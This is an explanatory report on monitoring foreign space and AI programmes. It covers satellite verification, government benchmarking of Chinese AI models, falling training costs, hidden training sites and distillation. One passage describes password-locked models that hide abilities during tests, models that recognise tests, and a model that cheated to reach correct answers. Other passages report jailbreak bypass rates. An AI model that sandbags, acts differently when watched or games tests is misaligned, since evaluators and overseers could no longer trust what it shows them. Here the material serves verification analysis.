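The treaty does give states a right to visit one another's facilities, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article XII, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, opens stations, equipment and vehicles there to other parties on a basis of reciprocity, after reasonable advance notice. No state has a base on the Moon, and the treaty gives no similar right to visit satellites, which armed forces use every day. Under Article XI, states agree to tell the UN Secretary-General about the nature, location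 and results of their space activities, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable".

A separate convention of 1975 requires states to register each object they launch into space with the UN, giving the date and place of launch, the basic shape of its orbit and its "general function". Russia usually registers a military satellite as intended for assignments on behalf of its defence ministry, which could describe a camera, a radio relay or a weapon.

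### Tracking an object without knowing its purpose

States learn much more from their own instruments. A radar sends out pulses and times the echoes to find a satellite's distance. The change in the echo's frequency, called the Doppler shift, gives the satellite's speed towards or away from the radar. A few such measurements are enough to calculate the orbit. But the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object ten times as far away returns a ten-thousandth of the signal. Monitors so rely mainly on telescopes that pick up reflected sunlight to track satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up.

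The United States tracks tens of thousands of objects in orbit, most of them debris, and publishes many of their orbits. Private companies also track objects with radars and telescopes. A state is therefore unlikely to hide a large satellite for long, but it can easily hide the satellite's purpose.

Repair satellites show why it is hard to judge purpose from behaviour. In February 2020 an American servicing craft, MEV-1, docked with a communications satellite that was running low on fuel and took over its steering. In January 2022 China's Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of geostationary orbit. Each craft approached a satellite that was not designed for docking, took hold of it and moved it. An attacker would do the same to a working satellite, and an observer with a telescope could not tell whether the owner had given permission.

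Observers can also disagree about the purpose of something they have all tracked. In July 2020 a Russian satellite, Cosmos 2543, released a fast-moving object near another Russian satellite. The United States and Britain called this a weapons test. Russia said it was inspecting its own equipment.

### Cosmos 2553

Russia launched Cosmos 2553 in February 2022, weeks before invading Ukraine, into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up that few other satellites use. According to The Independent, Russia's defence ministry called the satellite a "technological spacecraft" for testing new instruments exposed to radiation and heavy charged particles.

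Two years later, on 14 February 2024, the chairman of the House intelligence committee asked President Joe Biden to declassify information about a "serious national security threat". A White House spokesman then indirectly confirmed that the threat was a new Russian anti-satellite weapon, according to PISM's *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities*. Leaks suggested that the weapon was nuclear. Russia denied the allegation.

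The United States and Japan took the matter to the UN Security Council. Their draft resolution reaffirmed Article IV and urged states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, although the treaty does not forbid developing them. On 24 April 2024 thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, arguing that the council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. Such a ban would have been much harder to verify because many ordinary satellites could do damage.

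On 3 May Mallory Stewart, a senior arms control official at the State Department, publicly questioned Russia's explanation that the satellite was for accelerated testing of electronics. She said the radiation in its orbit was not strong enough for that. She did not name the satellite, but Breaking Defense (2024) confirmed that it was Cosmos 2553 and added that no US official had claimed it was carrying a nuclear weapon.

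Engineers run accelerated tests to compress years of radiation damage into a short time, so they would want the orbit with the most radiation. SWP (2025), a German research institute, notes that radiation in this orbit is very high, but that the US government considers it too low for the tests Moscow described. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, suggested other reasons for choosing such a remote orbit: an experiment there would put fewer satellites at risk and be hard to monitor.

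The orbit makes the official explanation less likely, but it does not show that the satellite is connected to nuclear weapons. Washington had other evidence, since its intelligence services have, according to SWP, watched a Russian nuclear anti-satellite programme for almost a decade. A country without such services could calculate the orbit itself, but it had to trust Washington about the link to nuclear weapons.

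SWP says the current consensus is that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon. American media, citing officials, report that it carries a dummy warhead. If the warhead is a dummy, Russia has not broken Article IV, which covers only real weapons. A dummy and a real warhead would look alike from the ground. In the 1980s a NASA solar observatory detected gamma rays from working nuclear reactors on Soviet satellites. A warhead in storage gives off far less radiation, so a detector would have to be very close.

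Tracking did reveal the satellite's condition. When a satellite tumbles end over end, some parts move towards the radar while others move away, which disturbs the smooth Doppler pattern of a stable craft. Payload's *Tumbling Russian Sat Highlights Counterspace Threat* reports that ground radars belonging to LeoLabs, a private American company, picked up such a change in November 2024. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025) reports that in December the company had "high confidence" that the satellite was tumbling. Analysts concluded that it had probably stopped working, while governments were still arguing about why Russia had launched it.

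### Why destroying a satellite is easier to monitor

On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its own old weather satellites and broke it into more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in November 2021, which created about 1,500 such pieces and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their spacecraft. Anyone with a suitable radar could follow the fragments and trace their orbits back to the time and place of the collision.

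In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December, 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on all countries to make the same promise. Nine voted against, including Russia and China. A monitor can check such a promise by finding out whether anyone has blown up a satellite, without knowing what the missile was designed for or what its owner intended.

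The promise is easy to check partly because it covers so little. A state can still keep its missiles, practise by aiming them at an empty point in space, and jam satellites or damage them with a laser without producing debris. By the time a violation is detected, the debris is already in orbit, where some of it may stay for decades.

Other rules about conduct could apply earlier. For example, states could agree to give notice before bringing a satellite within 50 kilometres of another country's. Radars and telescopes can measure that distance whether the approaching satellite is a repair craft or a weapon, and the other country would have time to react before the two met.

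### How a government tests a foreign model

The same distinction applies to AI. A ban on models designed for cyberattack would require a monitor to prove what the developer had intended. If the rule instead barred companies from publishing models that help strangers break into computers, a monitor could download a published model and test whether it gives that help. As with an anti-satellite test, though, the monitor would see a breach only once the damage was hard to undo, because nobody can recall published weights.

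How freely a government can test a foreign model depends on how the model is released. If a company publishes the weights, the government can run the model on its own chips as often as it likes without the company seeing its questions. If the company offers only an online service, it can see the questions, change the model or close the government's account.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights. According to CAISI (2026), staff ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. They then repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result, which made a faulty setup unlikely.

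CAISI next tested the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For the hacking and software tasks, the model worked as an agent, with a fixed limit on how much text it could read and write. CAISI had chosen the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on their answers.

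The table gives the scores on six of the nine.

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
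| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Built by CAISI from a university's challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek scored close to the American models on the public tests but well below them on the two private ones. It may have trained on material resembling the public questions. The private tests may also be harder, since several of the public ones are too easy to show much difference between the best models.

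To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with one level of ability and each task as a question with one level of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The single score does not show how much the gap varies by subject. In the table, it is 3 percentage points in one subject and 39 in another.

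CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, also looked at security. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This weakness matters most for misuse by criminals who download a model, because a government that wanted to misuse its own country's model could have the safeguards removed.

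CAISI is not neutral, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its 2025 results with the words "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were more expensive.

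### A joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) together tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their result was very different from the one in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which had reported that the model beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see.

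For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI first asked Kimi K3 to attack flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. They report that in 41 tasks it never ran its own code on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

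The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

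The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Real incidents can supply some of the missing evidence about defended networks. A joint report by the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The incident shows that people use such models against defended targets, but it does not show how much of the work the model did.

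Speed matters too, because anyone can use published weights while the testers are still working. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, 36 days after its release, and those on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after 22 days. The preliminary Kimi K3 results took seven days. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a translation of its report on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (2026). Three days would allow a quick check of safeguards, but probably not a careful search for what a model can do.

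### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They find the American model that performs most like a new Chinese one and count the time between the two releases. Results for the same model can differ widely. The figures here come from CAISI, DeepSeek and AISI's trends report, which covers only hacking.

| Chinese model | Who tested it | Closest American model | Gap |
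|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, hacking only | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, hacking only | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The two institutes' agreement on GLM-5.2's hacking ability is reassuring because they used different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a lower figure for hacking than for overall ability, so the overall gap would mislead a government worried about cyberattacks.

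The gap has narrowed since 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's estimate that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Clark adds that the gap was longer on simulated networks, where a model has to keep an attack going over many steps.

In June 2026 officials told Axios that China and Japan had narrowed the gap with leading American AI models faster than intelligence agencies had expected. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* does not say what the agencies had predicted, so the size of their error is unknown. Published tests may have led the agencies to expect slower progress. In December 2025 CAISI had called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model. Both models solved 40 per cent of one set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. Testing the latest release is a poor way to predict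 the next one, particularly when developers can progress faster by training on the answers of a rival's model.

A forecast from August 2026 predicted that China would reach a "Mythos-class" capability by the end of the year. Anthropic had limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because the model could build complete cyberattack programs by itself. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

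By late September the forecast looked largely right, at least for one skill. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks without help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they could compare the two models directly, which few outsiders could do. Using simple techniques, they bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

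Other tests suggest a larger gap. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Anthropic also had a newer model, Mythos 5, by June. China had caught up with what an American company could do in April, which is enough to worry a bank or a hospital even if the best models have since improved.

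Estimates disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American models is growing or shrinking. 박 (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times* that in October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best American model in a general ranking. A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described a possible lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying American models. The House committee says nobody can safely assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity any longer.

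### What a test can miss

A poor score may reflect the tester's effort rather than the model's ability. Getting the best performance out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, can take better tools, more computation, several attempts or further training. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune the setup for them. A foreign military with months to spend on one model could do considerably more to improve its performance. A test therefore establishes only the minimum a model can do, and a model that failed to complete an attack might succeed when someone else uses it.

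Scores can also be too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in some of Irregular's tests. A tester who counts only correct answers would credit such a model with skills it had not used, so the tester also has to read through what it did.

A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when somebody tests it. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers could train a model to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. Without the password, the model did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge but performed normally on everything else. A state could in principle publish such a model and keep the password secret. Some models may also recognise a test even if nobody intended them to, because test questions tend to look artificial.

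Testers can partly overcome this problem when a model's weights are published. Also in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a password-locked model on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. A government can do this with a downloaded model, but usually not with one it reaches through a foreign company's website. The tester must also suspect a particular ability and have good examples of it, which may be hard to find for a skill that no known model has.

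None of this helps with a model that nobody outside has seen. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". The published gap is between models that companies have released, and companies in both countries keep stronger models to themselves for a time. Chinese developers have so far released many of their best models openly, which has made those models unusually easy to test. But according to the House committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones.

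## Why software outruns the monitors

If China kept its best models at home, other governments would have to judge its progress mainly from chips, buildings and electricity. These show how much computing power a developer has, but each year they reveal less about what it can do with that power, because developers can make their models more capable without adding chips.

### How fast training gets cheaper

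Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so training a model of a given ability takes less computation each year. If the yearly reduction factor, g, is 3, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train this year will take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after, provided the training run lasts equally long.

Nobody knows g precisely. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues put it at about 3, using data from 2012 to 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that g lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached a given ability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. It estimated g at 60 with one averaging method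 and 16 with another.

MIRI's measure comes closest to what a monitor needs to know, because a hidden project would also be trying to match a known ability with little compute. But it relies on few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method, got estimates ranging from 2 to 400, and called the approach "quite unreliable".

Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and the standard tests soon become too easy to show long-term trends. One critic has argued that progress could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers suggests. Individual comparisons still suggest rapid change. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but did much better on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that g was between 2 and 5.

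### When a training site drops out of sight

Satellites find data centres fairly reliably down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose a dangerous model takes S H100-equivalents to train today, and call the detection limit D. After t years the same model takes S ÷ gᵗ, which equals D when

t = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With S = 100,000, D = 10,000 and g = 3, this takes about 2.1 years. With Ho's best guess of 10, it takes one year.

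| Value of g | Where it comes from | Starting from 100,000 H100-equivalents | Starting from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's 2026 range | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 | High end of Ho's 2026 range | 7 months | 14 months |

A million H100-equivalents is close to the size of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

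The true times could be shorter. A developer who trained for 360 days instead of 90 would need only a quarter of the chips. With g at 10, that would cut the time from one year to about five months, although a longer run gives insiders and inspectors more time to notice it. Newer chips would also shorten the times, because they fit more computing power into 10 megawatts and so raise D.

They could also be longer, because some improvements save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical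 improvement that cuts computation by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000 at 10²⁵. If most progress is like this, a small hidden site benefits less than the published estimates of g suggest.

But the experiments used very little computing power. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 30 million times as many as the largest experiment in the paper. Nobody has shown that a site with 10,000 chips gains much less than one with 100,000.

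A hidden site of this size matters more under a rule with a low compute limit. The four proposed agreements that would ban large training runs set their limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest of these limits in three days and the highest in about eight years.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as training becomes more efficient, the search for hidden sites will fail before other methods do. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres remain effective for longer because they cover every chip, even when a violation requires only a few. If governments could track all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

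### Improving a finished model

Fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run, typically takes less than 1 per cent as much computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the main run used 100,000 chips for 100 days, 1 per cent would be 1,000 chips for 100 days or all 100,000 for one day, and satellite imagery would be unlikely to reveal either.

Some developers now put much more effort into further training a model after its initial training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model. A monitor who used training computation to rank the two models by capability would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 first.

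Epoch AI found in August 2025 that reasoning models, which spend extra computation on each problem before they answer, were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats longer reasoning as a loophole in training limits, since it can bring a model to frontier ability with no additional training. A limit on the computation used for reasoning would also become outdated, because models need less computation each year to solve the same problem.

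*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated this saving from the falling price of using open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined one estimate of this kind with three based on training and arrived at a saving of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

These changes most weaken limits on the size of the main training run. One proposed agreement adds a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training, but 100 H100s could reach that in about a month, and a site that small looks ordinary from outside. Long reasoning on hard problems is easier to monitor if it takes many chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of it may be possible only on large clusters that governments would already be watching. Testers can also give a model a lot of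 computation and measure how much its scores improve.

### Learning from another company's model

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability but took only 3 per cent as much computation to train, according to Epoch AI. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

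Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Fortune (2026) also reported the allegations, but the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

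Distillation makes it harder to judge a developer's abilities from its chips. When a Chinese developer distils a stronger model from an American company, much of the computation behind the new model has already taken place in the data centre that trained the stronger one, so a satellite survey or chip inventory in China would miss it. The best evidence is in the American company's account records, where investigators can look for shared payment details or similar questions sent from many accounts. If the stronger model's weights are public, the developer can run it privately and leave no such records.

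IFP recommends that several US agencies help companies counter distillation by adversaries. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, since someone has to train the stronger model first. Countering it could slow some competitors, but monitors would still need to test the new models directly.

### One training run at many sites

A company can also divide a training run among several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of private fibre-optic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

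Satellites could still find every site, because even the smallest would have a capacity of 300 megawatts. They could not show that the sites were working on one model, so a rule based on the size of each site would miss the training run. Permits for the cable might reveal the connection, and network taps could measure the traffic.

Training over the ordinary internet is harder. With a typical home upload speed and no special methods, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). To avoid this delay, developers let each participant train alone for many steps and then exchange only a compressed summary of the changes.

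*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest run of this kind so far. Participants, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, could join and leave freely. They trained separately for 30 steps at a time, then shared updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the run shows that the method works at this size but not that it can produce a leading model.

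In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest completed training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. The computation used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips this decade.

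Volunteers are a poor guide to what a government could do, however, because a government could buy chips and place them in many small buildings. Epoch AI extrapolates from small experiments that a run split among 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one, and a run split among 100 would need about 2.5 times as much. A state with 250,000 H100s could therefore replace one site of 100,000 with 100 sites of 2,500 each, all well below the satellite limit.

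Splitting the training run across 100 sites helps a state hide it from satellites, but the run then needs more chips in total, which makes the state more exposed to chip accounting. The state also needs staff at every site, any of whom could talk. Barnett suggests that internet providers look for unusual data transfers between sites, though a capable adversary might disguise them. Barnett also suggests that agreements cap the total memory of unmonitored clusters.

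### AI systems that do AI research

All these developments could speed up if AI systems took over more of the research. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they could fully automate it by 2028, IFP reports. OpenAI already shows signs of this. Contributors to its Codex coding tool completed very demanding tasks on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. The evidence is mixed on whether AI as a whole is improving faster. Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a higher trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

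Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. For that to happen, each doubling of total research effort must more than double the efficiency with which AI systems do research. Otherwise each round of improvement is too small to sustain the acceleration. Dividing the yearly growth of efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, by that of research staff, 0.86, gives a central estimate of 1.07, barely above the required 1. AI systems must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will delay the rest.

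Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are poor and come from the past. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that the returns may be lower than estimated, because computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover and some improvements work well only in large training runs. Automated researchers might overcome this by learning more from small experiments.

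Even a temporary acceleration would matter to monitors. If g rose from 10 to 100, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could shrink to the detection limit in six months instead of a year. Human sources would also become less useful, and Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective. The automated researchers would still need chips, so records of chip-hours in declared data centres could show how much computing a company was using for research.

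### Thirteen minutes to copy a model

According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy them in about 13 minutes, far less time than inspections, construction or diplomacy take.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| Further training with 1 per cent of the computation of a 100-day run, on the same chips | 1 day |
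| IAEA goal for detecting a loss of separated plutonium | 1 month |
| A large training run | About 100 days |
| A tenfold fall in the computation needed, with g at 10 | 1 year |
| Google's first Omaha building, from clearing the land to operation | 29 months |
| New security features reaching a meaningful share of the world's AI chips | Several years |
| Wider IAEA inspection powers after Iraq, from the start of work to the Additional Protocol | 4 years |
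| Connecting a new site of more than 200 megawatts to the American grid | More than 55 months |

Construction and grid applications, the slow events at the bottom of the table, give monitors years of warning when a developer needs a new site. But a developer that already has the chips can complete a run in about the time the IAEA allows itself to detect a loss of plutonium in used fuel. If monitors checked monthly and took another month to confirm a suspicion, they would have about 40 days left to act. If they checked only once a year, they could miss the whole run.

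Finding a training run afterwards is much less useful. A developer could hand over a forbidden model and delete it from every declared machine, but Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains. Ordinary training spreads many copies across different chips and saves earlier versions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state delay inspectors for 108 hours, which is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model nearly 500 times, one after another.

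Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. Once such a model exists, governments have to watch much smaller clusters to control its use.

An agreement to pause development also becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop improving their AI, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. The model assumes that installed computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond to it.

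In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is not worth starting. The exact times mean little, because Gan assumed the values each country places on winning and on safety. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, because it follows from letting chips accumulate during a pause, and a limit on new chips would slow the decline.

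### Do the best models still need giant clusters?

Most of these problems concern developers trying to match an ability someone else has already reached. Reaching it first still takes enormous computing power, so monitoring large clusters may reveal who is likely to do so, even if it cannot stop others from following.

Current spending suggests that efficient methods have not made large clusters unnecessary. The computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the annual growth in computing spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

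The threshold formula also gives the time a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take to match a leader's new ability, if S is the size of the leader's cluster when the leader first reaches that ability. If leading clusters grow by a factor c each year, the delay lengthens by ln(c) ÷ ln(g) years annually. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If leading clusters grow at that rate and g is 10, the delay lengthens by about five months a year. For a leader's cluster the size of Colossus 2, the delay would already be about two years.

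The reply therefore holds for small hidden sites, which should fall further behind the leaders while clusters keep growing this fast. Known companies with large clusters can follow much sooner, as Z.ai did when it matched one of Mythos Preview's main hacking skills in about four months.

A model that can help someone design a pathogen remains dangerous even after the leading developers have built better ones. Large clusters are also an imperfect guide to who is ahead. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over the same year, much faster than total computing capacity, so a new cluster may be used to run agents rather than to train the next model.

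A government that wants early warning can still learn a good deal by monitoring the largest sites. It could use the time before smaller developers have a similar model to prepare defences, for example by fixing the software flaws that the new model can find. Monitoring the largest sites helps much less if the government wants to prevent anyone from building such a model, because it has to find the smaller developers too.

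### Limits that move

An agreement could lower its compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold each year (g = 10), a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²² after three years to cover the same models. Three H100s could reach that in about 90 days. Inspectors who started with a few hundred large data centres would then have to inspect universities, hospitals and small businesses too. Barnett expects control through computing power to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a dangerous model.

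Governments could avoid negotiating each reduction by writing a schedule into the agreement, but a fixed schedule would soon be wrong if they had misjudged g. Suppose the schedule cut the limit tenfold each year, or 100-fold over two years. If g were 2, the limit should have fallen only fourfold, so it would be 25 times too strict and would catch much harmless work. If g were 50, the limit should have fallen 2,500-fold, so it would be 25 times too loose.

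A technical committee could instead review the evidence every few months. It would need recent data on training efficiency, which companies treat as a trade secret, and each review would reopen the political negotiations. Daley expects some objections to identify real faults, but also expects opponents to use others to make the whole agreement look unverifiable. A country with many small clusters might also resist a lower threshold that brought them under inspection while its rival's large sites were already covered.

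Another option is to treat the threshold as a trigger for closer attention. A developer whose training run exceeded it would have to declare the run and have the finished model tested, and the results would determine what the developer could do next. Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified limit on computation, or on a test score, needs separate analysis to show that it addresses the danger. This approach could still work if the threshold were somewhat out of date, but it would miss a dangerous model trained below it.

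Governments could also try to slow the fall in g by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions of this kind. Monitors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is possible while relatively few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and a state would have to open its classified AI programmes to show that it was not doing the restricted research in secret.

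## From uncertain signs to a finding

A government that monitors foreign AI will mostly collect hints, such as a building with more cooling than its owner can explain, or an engineer's account of an undeclared training run. Someone has to decide what the hints mean together and whether they justify accusing another state. The IAEA has long experience with such decisions because it must reach a conclusion every year about each country where it applies safeguards.

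### How the IAEA judges a country

The agency calls this work state evaluation. Krawec explains that its analysts draw on what the state reports, what inspectors collect on site, and other material such as scientific papers or anything one government volunteers about another. They compare these sources, so a state that falsifies its accounts also has to make the false figures match the inspectors' samples and its trading partners' export records.

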